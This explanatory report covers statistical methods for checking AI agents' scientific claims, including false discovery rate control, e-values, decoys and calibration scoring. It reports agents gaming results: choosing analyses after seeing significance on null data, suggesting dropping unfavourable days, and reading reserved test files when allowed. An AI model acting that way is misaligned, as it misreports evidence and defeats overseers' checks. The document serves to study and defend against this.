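That description of the data is called the null hypothesis. In the gene example, it might be that cells with and without the gene repair their DNA equally fast. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the actual one if the null hypothesis is true. When the null hypothesis is true and the test is sound, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 5% of them fall below 0.05. The chance that a claim is false also depends on the base rate, so a p-value of 0.05 does not mean that this chance is 5%.

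The oldest remedy for running many tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. It limits the chance of accepting even one false claim, which is stricter than most searches need. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) proposed limiting the false discovery rate (FDR) instead. Its procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives the one at rank i a limit of i × q ÷ m, where q is the target FDR and m is the number of tests. It then accepts the claim with the largest p-value that is within its limit, along with every claim with a smaller p-value.

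Suppose an agent reports ten p-values and the target is 10%.

| Rank | p-value | Limit if there were 10 tests | Limit if there were 200 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.0010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.03 | 0.0015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.04 | 0.0020 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.06 | 0.0030 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.0035 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.0040 |
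| 9 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.0045 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.0050 |

With ten tests, the procedure accepts the first six claims. Bonferroni, which applies the same limit of 0.01 to every p-value, accepts two. But if these were the ten smallest p-values from 200 tests, the procedure would accept none.

The sixth claim, with a p-value of 0.041, shows why. Ten tests of false claims would produce an average of 0.41 p-values that low. The agent found six, so about 7% of them might be false, which is within the target. With 200 tests, chance alone could produce about eight, more than the agent found.

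The 10% is an average over many batches, so a particular list of six may contain no false claims or several. Among the accepted claims, the one with a p-value of 0.041 has much weaker support than the one with 0.001.

Benjamini and Hochberg's example was a trial that compared two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients. The trial's report concluded that one treatment reduced deaths in hospital, based on a p-value of 0.0095, without correcting for the 14 other outcomes in the same group of comparisons. With a Bonferroni correction at the 5% level, only the three outcomes with the smallest p-values are significant, and deaths are not among them. With Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure at the same level, the reduction in deaths is also significant.

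### Counting every test an agent ran

Whether the six claims stand depends on a number, 10 or 200, that the agent's report may not include. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) calls this problem "invisible forking". AI-assisted analysis leaves no usable record of the versions tried unless someone sets one up, whereas an analyst trying many versions by hand has to make an effort to leave no trace.

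In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) measured how much the hidden search matters. They simulated trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, each measured twice. The programme had no effect on any of the outcomes. They asked AI agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a statistically significant result 54% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% and GPT-6-Luna 98%. A sound test chosen in advance would have produced one about 5% of the time.

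The analyses were mostly sound. When the researchers ran GPT-6-Luna's finished programs on new simulated data that again contained no effect, between 4.1% and 5.9% of the results were significant. The agent went wrong by choosing the analysis after seeing which ones gave significant results. Some agents tried to correct for multiple tests, but the correction failed because they chose which tests to count after looking at the data.

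A reviewer who sees only the final report is unlikely to notice that an agent chose its result from many analyses. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had each agent try 100 statistical models and report one. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 reports, although agents given opposing beliefs had often reached opposing conclusions from the same data. When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration part of the study with two newer models, the assigned beliefs no longer had an effect, but one of the models, GPT-6-Luna, still favored significant results.

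People who want a positive result can make false discoveries more likely. According to *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026), an agent for analysing product experiments sometimes suggested dropping the readings from unfavourable days. The team now audits completed sessions for requests from users and suggestions from the agent of this kind.

An evaluator should count all the tests in the logs, including those the agent abandoned. If the logs are incomplete, the simplest remedy is to specify the analysis in advance and run it once on data the agent has never seen.

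When there are no new data, Gunsilius and colleagues suggest running the agent again. They reset it, give it many random subsamples of the original data, and record whether it picks the same analysis. Let p be the original p-value. Let a be how often the agent picks the analysis on subsamples where its p-value is p or lower, and b how often it does so on the others. The corrected p-value is:

p × a ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

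If an agent ignores the results when choosing an analysis, a equals b and p is unchanged. In one application, GPT-6-Luna examined a survey from 46 countries and reported that support for government help for the unemployed was lower where there were more immigrants (p = 0.0123). It had tried six outcomes and chosen this one because "it has the clearest negative estimate". On replay, it picked the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 others. The corrected p-value is about 0.03, which is weaker evidence but still significant at the 5% level.

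In the simulated trials without an effect, this correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's rate of significant results from 98% to 5.1%, but it required 640 replays per analysis. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected an effect in 49.5% of trials, compared with 78.8% for a test specified in advance. The method also assumes that the agent makes similar choices on small samples and on the full data, and that nobody rewrote its instructions after seeing early results.

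### When the claims never stop arriving

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs the full list of p-values before it can accept any claim. A system that runs for months doesn't have that list while it is still running, and people may want to act on its first claims before it has generated the later ones.

Foster and Stine's method, alpha-investing, treats the permitted error as a budget. Each test uses up some of the budget, and each discovery restores some. However, *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015) notes that the method has no general guarantee for the FDR. The method instead controls a related quantity based on the average numbers of false discoveries and of all discoveries. In that paper, Javanmard and Montanari introduced a rule called LORD that controls the FDR, provided the p-values are independent.

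LORD sets the limit for test number t as:

limit = γₜ × W + (q − W) × (the sum of γₜ₋ₛ over all earlier discoveries s)

Here q is the target, W is the starting budget, and γ₁, γ₂, γ₃, … are weights that shrink towards zero and add up to at most 1. The first part allocates the starting budget. The second allocates the budget added by each discovery, mostly to claims that come soon after it.

Sargsyan's example uses a target of 5% and a starting budget of 0.005. The first limit is 0.00027, and the first p-value, 0.00009, is below it. That discovery raises the next limit to 0.00247. The second p-value, 0.048, would count as significant on its own, but it is above this limit, so the claim fails. The limit then drops to 0.00057, and the third claim passes with a p-value of 0.00001.

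Later rules waste less of the budget. SAFFRON estimates how many hypotheses are false. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (2022) explains that SAFFRON can make more discoveries than LORD when there are many strong effects. ADDIS, described in *Online error control for platform trials* (2022), also discards the weakest signals. For agents working in parallel, *Asynchronous Online Testing of Multiple Hypotheses* (2018) adapts LORD and SAFFRON to tests that overlap in time, crediting a discovery only when its test has finished.

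### Software that makes an agent register its tests

These rules exist as software libraries, but an agent can forget to call a library or ignore its output. In Sargsyan's system, first posted in November 2025, the only function for testing a hypothesis also updates the LORD budget, and a program that skips the update will not compile.

Sargsyan simulated 2,000 hypotheses, of which 10% were true.

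| Method | Share of discoveries that were false | Share of true effects found |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every p-value up to 0.05 | 41% | 64% |
| LORD with a 5% target | 1.1% | 29% |

The first method finds about 128 of the 200 true effects, along with 90 false ones. LORD finds about 58 true effects and usually no more than one false one. Someone able to follow up 90 false leads might reasonably prefer the first list, as long as nobody presents it as a list of discoveries.

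The budget works only if the p-values are valid. A common test for comparing two machine-learning models runs them repeatedly on overlapping parts of the same data, but treats the results as independent. In Sargsyan's check, its false positive rate was 37% instead of the nominal 5%. When the system used this test on five proposed improvements to a wine classifier, three passed LORD's strict limits with p-values below 0.0001. A valid test on separate data gave p-values between 0.125 and 1 for the same three. One of them, rescaling the measurements, does help on these data, but the evidence for it was far weaker than the first test suggested.

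The system runs the statistical test itself and reserves a separate portion of data for each hypothesis. The agent can search the remaining data without limit, and those searches need not be counted as tests because they cannot influence the reserved data. With 100 hypotheses, however, each final test gets only a hundredth of the reserved data.

An instruction isn't enough to keep the agent away from the reserved data. Sargsyan had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write programs under a prompt that rewarded only accuracy and encouraged it to use any test data it could find. All 99 working programs read the reserved file when they could, and none succeeded in a sandbox without the file. The sandbox was still a separate component, and the wine example did not use it. The system also can't stop an agent from comparing its idea with a deliberately weak alternative, so a person still has to check what each hypothesis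 was tested against.

### Evidence that can be multiplied

P-values are hard to use when research proceeds step by step, because a researcher who keeps adding data until p falls below 0.05 will eventually reach that threshold for many false claims. E-values avoid this problem.

An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis that there is no effect. It is like the money left after betting $1 against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If the null hypothesis is true, the bettor can't expect to profit, so a large win is evidence against it. When there is no effect, the chance of an e-value of 20 or more is at most 5%, because a higher chance would push the expected value above 20 × 0.05 = 1.

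Suppose three experiments in a row give e-values of 3, 4 and 2. None reaches the threshold of 20 alone, but their product, 3 × 4 × 2 = 24, does. Multiplying is like staking all the winnings on the next bet, and it is valid if each bet is fair given the earlier results. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) explains that the chance of the running product ever reaching 20 is then at most 5%, so the researcher may check it after every experiment and stop at any time. If the three experiments reused the same data, multiplying could be invalid. Averaging is always allowed, as Wang and Ramdas (2020) note in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, but here it gives only 3.

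Wang and Ramdas also adapted the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to e-values. Their version, e-BH, sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and requires the one at rank k to be at least m ÷ (k × q). For ten claims (m = 10) and a target of 10% (q = 0.1), the requirements are 100, 50, 33.3, 25, 20, ..., 10. If the e-values are 120, 60, 40, 26, 8 and five values below 3, the fourth is the last to meet its requirement, so e-BH accepts the first four claims.

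The advantage of e-BH is that its guarantee holds however the e-values depend on one another. The original procedure's guarantee covers only independent p-values and some that tend to rise and fall together. Otherwise, according to *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025), its FDR can exceed the target by a factor of roughly the logarithm of the number of tests. For 200 tests the factor is about 5, so with a 10% target, about half of the discoveries could be false in the worst case. Claims from one AI model often share data, methods and assumptions, so they are related in ways that nobody can describe exactly.

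If e-BH accepts R claims, each accepted claim has an e-value E of at least m ÷ (R × q), so its share of the accepted list, 1 ÷ R, is at most q × E ÷ m. The expected share of false claims on the list is therefore at most q ÷ m times the sum of the average e-values of all the false claims. There are at most m false claims, each with an average e-value of at most 1, so the expected share is at most q. This proof works even if the e-values are related, because the average of a sum always equals the sum of the averages.

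However, a p-value loses much of its strength when it is converted into an e-value, for example with the formula 1 ÷ (2√p). A p-value of 0.05 becomes an e-value of only 2.2, and an e-value of 20 requires a p-value of 0.000625. The smallest of the ten p-values in the first table becomes 15.8, and e-BH would accept none of the claims. Wang and Ramdas therefore recommend e-values mainly where they arise naturally or where the assumptions behind the p-values are doubtful.

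The e-BH procedure also doesn't protect against an error shared across claims. It allows e-values to be correlated, but each must still average at most 1 when its claim is false. If ten safety studies rely on the same mistaken theory, all ten e-values may be too high, and the guarantee on the false discovery rate would then no longer apply.

### POPPER, an agent that tries to refute hypotheses

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, an AI system built around e-values and named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by trying to refute its theories. POPPER assumes that a hypothesis is false, works out what the data should then show, and tests that prediction. One agent designs each test with access to a dataset's column names but not its values. An AI model rejects tests that are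 insufficiently relevant to the hypothesis, and a second agent runs the rest. The system converts each test's p-value into an e-value and keeps a running product of the e-values. For a 10% error rate, it accepts the hypothesis once the product reaches 10.

One hypothesis was that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling molecule. The first test looked for physical interactions between the relevant proteins and found none (p = 1), so the total fell to 0.5. The second found that ZAP70 tends to be active in the same tissues as genes related to interleukin-2 (p = 0.0088), which raised the total to 2.67. The third test failed to run. The fourth linked rare variants of ZAP70 to immune traits (p = 0.00047), which raised the total to 30.78, half of what the three p-values alone would give. The system therefore seems to have counted the failed test as one that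 found nothing.

To measure false positives, the researchers shuffled the columns of their datasets so that no real relationship remained, then counted how often POPPER still accepted a hypothesis.

| Set of hypotheses | Accepted on shuffled data (target 10%) | Accepted on real data | Accepted on shuffled data without the relevance check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoveryBench (six fields) | 10.3% | 63.8% | 13.4% |
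| Genes and interleukin-2 | 8.2% | 58.0% | 34.0% |
| Genes and interferon-gamma | 8.5% | 59.1% | 30.0% |

Nine biologists and bioinformaticians had error rates similar to POPPER's on the interleukin-2 hypotheses but took almost ten times as long. POPPER's results depend heavily on the model it uses. With Claude 3.5 Haiku in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it accepted 78% of the interleukin-2 hypotheses on shuffled data.

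Two genes may be active in the same tissues because both belong to immune cells, even if neither regulates the other. The second ZAP70 test could then give a small p-value although the hypothesis is false. The tests on shuffled data can't show how often POPPER makes this error, because shuffling the columns removes this kind of correlation along with any that regulation causes. The relevance check is supposed to catch such tests, but it rated 85% of a sample as strongly implied by the hypothesis, while human raters passed 77%.

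POPPER also controls the share of false hypotheses that it accepts, rather than the FDR, which is the share of accepted hypotheses that are false. With the interleukin-2 error rates, if 2% of the tested hypotheses were true, only about one in eight accepted hypotheses would be true. Huang and colleagues list FDR control as future work.

Others have since applied the same statistics to the agents themselves. *E-valuator* (2025) uses sequential testing to make the programs that check agents' work more reliable. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (Cho, Lindon and Kallus, 2026) estimates how many of an agent's decisions were right when nobody can label any of them. For example, an agent might keep changing a website when each experiment on the effect is noisy. Each decision gets an e-value that measures the evidence against it. In a simple version of the method, a decision scores 2 minus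 its e-value, or zero if that is negative, and the average score is an upper bound on the share of right decisions. If six of ten decisions have an e-value of 1 and four have 2 or more, the bound is 60%. Like the FDR, the bound holds on average over many runs. It is also only as informative as the experiments, since ten decisions with no evidence either way would get a bound of 100%.

### Decoys

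If evaluators don't trust an agent's p-values, they can measure its false discoveries directly with decoys, which are cases built to contain no discovery. This method is well established in protein identification, where a mass spectrometer breaks proteins into fragments and measures their masses, and software matches the measurements to a database of known sequences. Researchers add decoys to the database in the form of reversed or shuffled sequences that should not occur in nature. Any match to a decoy must be wrong, so the number of decoy matches indicates how many of the other matches are wrong.

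Suppose an agent reports 12 findings on 100 scrambled datasets and 40 on 100 real ones. If it makes false discoveries equally often on both, about 12 of the 40 findings on real data, or 30%, are false. But with only 100 scrambled datasets, the agent's long-run rate of false discoveries could plausibly be from 6 to 20 per 100 datasets, so between 15% and 50% of the 40 findings could be false.

The estimate also assumes that the agent works equally hard on both kinds of data and cannot tell them apart. In early experiments, Gunsilius and colleagues found that agents noticed when a dataset no longer matched its written description and spent time trying to explain the difference, so the researchers began to update the descriptions as well.

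Scrambling must also remove the effect in question while preserving everything else in the data that could mislead the agent. If it removes a labelling error or a difference between laboratories that produces false findings in the real data, the 30% estimate will be too low. But datasets with a real effect offer fewer chances for a false finding, which tends to make the estimate too high. For a randomised experiment, shuffling only the record of who received the treatment is a good choice because it keeps every other relationship in the data.

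Gunsilius and colleagues built decoys this way from two published economics experiments, and added an imaginary treatment to a third. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect on 97% of the 102 decoys. A finding by that agent under that prompt would therefore be almost no evidence of a real effect. An evaluator could learn this without knowing whether any real claim is true.

### False discoveries about AI models

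Researchers also use AI agents to search for patterns in how other models behave, such as the conditions under which a model gives unsafe advice. An agent that finds three striking examples may report a general tendency that does not exist. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) treat each reported behaviour as a hypothesis with a measurable null, for example that a model asked for pictures of cats in kitchens draws orange cats at least 40% of the time.

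They tested several existing methods, including asking the model about itself and having an investigator agent keep a research log. The tasks were harmless, such as finding out when a model hedges its answers or draws people as right-handed. Between 40% and nearly 100% of the reported behaviours were false discoveries. The researchers then used half of the permitted queries to search for candidate behaviours and the other half to test them on fresh data, and applied e-BH to the results. This brought the FDR down to around the 10% target, but the methods found 36% fewer true behaviours on average.

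Part of that loss arises because e-BH requires researchers to set a maximum number of hypotheses in advance. If they allow for 100 and test only 40, every requirement is 2.5 times stricter than necessary. The team's own method, DISCO, uses the number actually tested. This would normally break the guarantee, because an agent may change how many hypotheses it tests after getting promising results. In its standard form, DISCO therefore hides the target model's answers from the part of the system that chooses the next hypothesis, which receives only a coarse grade of the evidence so far. With a 10% target, DISCO found more true behaviours than the other methods with the same guarantee.

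There is no list of a model's true behaviours, so Madras and colleagues estimated the false discovery rate by trying to replicate each finding with 100 new queries. Their figures show how often a pattern holds up on prompts of the same kind, but not whether it would appear with other prompts.

### Claims with no error rate to control

Some claims have no null hypothesis that anyone can turn into data. It is unclear what a dataset would look like if a proposed definition of agency were wrong, or how to make a convincing decoy by scrambling an argument that a powerful model will leave its monitoring switched on. Unless we can solve these problems, we can't compute valid p-values or e-values for such claims, or estimate how many are false by counting the decoys that are accepted.

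Treating an AI model's rating of the evidence as an e-value can let through more false claims than the target allows. Huang and colleagues tried this in a version of POPPER that still had data to work with. With a 10% target, it accepted 15% of the hypotheses on shuffled data in one set, 18% in another and 2% in the third. They could detect these errors only because they had shuffled data to test the system on. For a claim about agency, the same kind of number would look just as precise, but nobody could find out how wrong it was. Filtering such claims through AI critics may remove some false ones, but the error rate would still be unknown.

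Often part of the claim can still be tested. For example, "The model left its monitoring on in 1,000 simulated deployments" has a null hypothesis, so an evaluator can include it in a batch whose false discovery rate is controlled at 10%. The evaluator has to judge separately whether the model will do the same in a real deployment, and the 10% rate does not apply to that inference.

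## Testing an AI's stated confidence before the answers are known

When nobody can calculate an error rate for a claim, evaluators may have only the AI system's own estimate, such as "80% sure that this gene helps cells repair their DNA". A single outcome can't show whether that figure was right, because even a well-calibrated system will be wrong about some claims. Researchers normally measure calibration over many claims, once the answers are known. When the answers are missing, the strongest substitute is to wait for some of them. Weaker substitutes are to check how the AI does on other questions, whether its answers are consistent with each other, and how well they predict the answers of other AI systems.

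### The Brier score

The usual measure of a set of probabilities is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each claim's stated probability (from 0 to 1) and its outcome (1 if true, 0 if false). Lower scores are better.

| Claim | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | True | 0.01 |
| B | 0.8 | False | 0.64 |
| C | 0.6 | True | 0.16 |
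| D | 0.3 | False | 0.09 |

The average here is 0.225. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, so this forecaster did only slightly better than someone who knew nothing, mostly because of one confident mistake.

Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by stating what they believe. Lower scores are better, and someone who thinks a claim has a 70% chance of being true can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, but 0.30 by saying 100%. The score also reflects how well forecasters tell true claims from false ones, which calibration alone does not measure.

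A low Brier score can be misleading when true claims are rare. If 2% of claims are true, a system that gives every claim a 2% chance scores about 0.02 without distinguishing true claims from false ones. Evaluators should therefore compare a system's score with that of a forecaster who always states the base rate.

### Forecasts scored later

The most direct substitute is to record the AI's stated probability now and score it when a proof, trial or replication settles the claim. The record needs a date and a definition of success, so that nobody can reinterpret the forecast afterwards.

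Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested a model's stated confidence on open problems in geometric analysis, which studies shapes using differential equations. On 12 August 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, with a probability for each. It then worked on them until 1 September. The researchers removed 13 problems, including some that people had already solved and two where the model had exploited a condition missing from the problem as written. The model's probabilities for the other 87 implied about 54 solutions, and it solved nine.

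| Stated chance of solving | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50% and far worse than the 0.093 for always saying 10%. But its ranking was useful. If you picked one solved and one unsolved problem at random, the model would have given the solved one the higher probability about 71% of the time. A mathematician with time for only a few problems would have done better by starting at the top of the model's list than by choosing at random.

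The 71% figure is uncertain because there were only nine successes, three of which came from one line of argument and two from another. The overconfidence may also be larger than it would be on problems chosen by someone else, because the model kept only problems it rated as promising, which favours those where it had overestimated its chances. The probabilities were for whether the model could solve a problem, not whether a solution it announced was right. The nine proofs passed a check in Lean, although some assume geometric facts that Lean's library cannot yet express.

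In the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), teams built automated systems to estimate the probability that each of a set of published findings in social and behavioural science would replicate in new data. The systems made these estimates before the outcomes were public, and the estimates were scored afterwards. In the next two rounds, the teams had earlier outcomes to learn from.

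| Round | Findings scored | Share that replicated | Teams that beat a constant 50% | Share replicated: lowest-rated fifth | Share replicated: highest-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 52% | 0 of 10 | 4 points below the highest-rated fifth | – |
| 2 | 130 | 55% | 15 of 15 | 33% | 78% |
| 3 | 41 | 46% | 8 of 15 | 29% | 61% |

The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* set a Brier score below 0.20 as the level at which AI systems that predict replication might become a practical way to evaluate research. In the last round, the systems could still separate stronger findings from weaker ones, but their probabilities were less accurate. The Center's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* suggests that the teams had got used to a higher replication rate. The new findings were also few and came from a different project, on health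 behaviour. These results show each team's best set of predictions, chosen after the outcomes were known, which makes the systems look better than they are.

### Which claims get answered first

Delayed scoring can mislead if the claims that get answers differ from the rest. Laboratories tend to start with claims that are exciting or cheap to test, and some claims can be settled early only if they are true. For example, a claim that a conjecture has a counterexample is settled as soon as someone finds one, but may stay open for decades if none exists. The settled claims of this kind would therefore include a larger share of true ones than the full set.

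*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports a bias in tests of AI forecasting that include questions resolved before their deadline. One dataset of questions that had resolved by January 2024 included "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" The answer had to be yes, because nobody could have confirmed a no until 2036. At least 3.8% of that dataset and 10% of another were questions that had resolved early in this way. Questions written from news reports have a similar bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened.

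Choosing claims for follow-up at random removes selection bias. Suppose an AI system makes 200 claims, each with 80% confidence. Half are cheap to test, and 90 of those 100 are true. The other half are expensive to test, and only 40 of those are true. If a laboratory tests only the cheap ones, it finds that 90% are true, and the system looks underconfident. But 130 of the 200 claims are true, or 65%, so the system is overconfident. A random sample of 20 claims would contain 13 true ones on average, which matches the overall rate.

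The laboratory can still test more of the cheap claims if it corrects for the uneven sampling. Suppose it tests each cheap claim with a probability of 50% and each expensive one with a probability of 10%. On average, it tests 50 cheap claims, of which 45 are true, and ten expensive ones, of which four are true. It then weights each tested claim by one divided by its chance of selection, so cheap claims count twice and expensive ones ten times. The estimated number of true claims is 45 × 2 + 4 × 10 = 130, which is correct.

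The same correction helps when people are paid for accurate forecasts. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) collected forecasts on thousands of published claims, of which researchers planned to check only about 250. Forecasters who could guess which claims would be checked might neglect the rest. Liu and colleagues therefore describe a market that divides the payment for each checked claim by that claim's chance of being selected. Careful forecasts then pay equally well, on average, for every claim.

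In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2025), 162 social scientists traded on whether 41 experiments would replicate. They knew that researchers would repeat the 12 with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two picked at random. If the random picks came from the 17 experiments in the middle, each of those had a 2 in 17 chance of being picked, so the result of each one picked should count 8.5 times in any estimate for all 41. Weights that large make the estimate unstable because it depends heavily on two results.

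Random selection also works only if the chosen tests are completed. In the last round of the replication challenge, 5 of the 46 selected claims had no completed replication, and those 5 may have differed from the rest. Random selection cannot help with a test that is too dangerous to run.

Even a completed replication can give the wrong answer. If its error rates are known, the score can be adjusted for them. Suppose a test wrongly passes 10% of false claims and wrongly fails 20% of true ones, and an AI gives a claim 80%. Its normal Brier score would be 0.04 if the claim were true and 0.64 if it were false. The adjusted scores are:

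- if the claim passes: (0.9 × 0.04 − 0.2 × 0.64) ÷ 0.7 = −0.13
- if the claim fails: (0.8 × 0.64 − 0.1 × 0.04) ÷ 0.7 = 0.73

The 0.7 is 1 minus the two error rates. A true claim passes 80% of the time, so its average adjusted score is 0.8 × (−0.13) + 0.2 × 0.73, or about 0.04, the same score the AI would have received if the truth were known. False claims average 0.64, which also matches the score they would have received. Liu and colleagues used this method to award monthly prizes before any replications were finished, so they estimated a stand-in for the truth, and its error rates, from the forecasts themselves. That step is riskier, because a mistake that most forecasters share would look like the truth.

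### Calibration on questions with known answers

For claims that nobody will test soon, evaluators can measure the AI's calibration on questions with known answers and hope that it carries over. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, because their confidence falls more slowly than their accuracy as questions get harder. An AI with the same pattern could look well calibrated on questions with known answers but be badly overconfident about a discovery.

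Results from 2026 suggest that a model's stated confidence can be a poor guide to whether its prediction is right. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 15 models could predict the outcomes of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models were right 14% to 26% of the time, and human experts about 20%. The models' accuracy stayed at around 20% however confident they were. By contrast, when the experts rated how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment, their accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since surpassed.

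More recent models also differ in how well calibrated they are. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol stated an average confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find, but became mildly overconfident when it was buried among other material. How the evidence is presented can therefore affect calibration, even if the questions are of the same kind.

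An evaluator who knows that a model is overconfident can try to correct its stated confidence. If only 60% of the claims it states with 90% confidence are true, the evaluator can read every 90% as 60%. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) tested whether such corrections still work on a different set of questions. The table gives Brier scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

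| Questions used to work out the correction | Standard correction | Correction using the model's written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model's own figures) | 0.233 | 0.233 |
| Other MMLU questions | 0.137 | 0.113 |
| TriviaQA, a general trivia quiz | 0.195 | 0.128 |
| PopQA, questions about less familiar facts | 0.439 | 0.240 |

Both corrections worked well when they were fitted on questions from the same exam as the test questions. The standard correction, when fitted on PopQA, nearly doubled the Brier score and did much worse than answering 50% every time. The correction that used the model's reasoning was more robust, but fitting it on PopQA was still slightly worse than making no correction. A correction fitted on ordinary exam questions could likewise make the probabilities for an open problem less accurate, and nobody would notice without the answers.

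Errors in the answer key can also make a model look less calibrated than it is. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports the effect of correcting a set of faulty questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on that set rose from 19% to 49%, and its calibration error fell from 74 to 45 on a 100-point scale. Answer keys are probably least reliable for the hardest questions, which are also the most like discovery claims.

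The best test questions are recent results that the model cannot have seen, from the same field as the claimed discovery and of similar difficulty. If the AI will write long reports, the test should ask for long reports too. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found no correlation between stated confidence and accuracy in long answers to science questions, because models stated high confidence almost regardless of whether they were right.

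### Consistency between answers

If an AI gives a 70% chance that a finding will replicate and a 45% chance that it won't, at least one of those estimates must be wrong, because the two should add up to 100%. Someone could exploit the mistake by selling the AI two bets, each paying $1 if it wins. Given its estimates, the AI should be willing to pay 70 cents for a bet that the finding replicates and 45 cents for a bet that it doesn't. It would then have paid $1.15 for a certain return of $1.

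Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed consistency checks for forecasting models in 2023, and found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often failed even simple ones. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to ten rules. One is that two wordings of the same question should get the same answer. Another is that the chance of two events both happening should equal the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second if the first happens. If a finding has a 60% chance of replicating, and a drug based on it would then have a 50% chance of working, the chance of both should be 30%.

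They measured each violation by the profit that a bettor could guarantee against a certain kind of automated market. For a pair of opposite claims with probabilities p and q, this is:

−2 × ln(√(p × (1 − q)) + √((1 − p) × q))

If the two probabilities add up to 1, the result is zero. For 0.70 and 0.45, it is about 0.024, which is above the 0.01 threshold that Paleka and colleagues set for failure. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed this check on more than half of the pairs.

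The researchers then compared the models' consistency with their Brier scores on questions that had since resolved. They measured the correlation between inconsistency and worse forecasts, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. For the rule about two events, the correlation was 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions from news reports. For opposite claims, it was 0.60 on the first set but −0.36 on the second, where the more consistent models tended to forecast slightly worse. The researchers acknowledge that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which would produce some correlation even if consistency did not improve forecasts.

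One experiment adjusted a model's probability estimates to make them consistent with each other. The model became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but did not reliably become more accurate or do better on other consistency rules. A model that always answers 50% passes several of the checks, including the one that requires the probabilities of a claim and its opposite to add up to 100%.

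A more informative set of answers can also be consistent and wrong. Suppose an AI gives each of two genes a 90% chance of helping with DNA repair and treats the two claims as independent. It should then give an 81% chance that both help and a 99% chance that at least one does. These four figures are consistent, but if neither gene helps, all four claims are false and the AI's Brier score is about 0.81, far worse than the 0.25 it would get by giving every claim a 50% chance. A good consistency score is therefore weak evidence that a probability is right, though a bad one is a good reason to distrust it.

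Later work supports this caution. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) tested several ways to score answers without an answer key. The correlation between their consistency score and correctness ranged from −0.02 to 0.15, depending on which model did the scoring.

### Peer prediction

Qiu and colleagues were mainly testing peer prediction, which scores an answer by how much it helps someone predict other people's answers. The idea is that people who know something about the same world will give related answers, so an informative answer from one of them should make the others' easier to guess. For AI models, it works like this:

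1. Several models answer the same question.
2. A separate model, which the researchers call the expert although it may be small and weak, estimates how likely model B was to give the answer it gave.
3. The expert reads model A's answer and makes the estimate again.
4. Model A's score is the logarithm of the second estimate divided by the first.
5. The program repeats this for every pair of models and averages each model's scores.

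An evaluator can score A's answer without knowing the right one. If reading A's answer raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 50%, A scores ln(0.5 ÷ 0.2) = 0.92. If it lowers the estimate to 10%, A scores −0.69.

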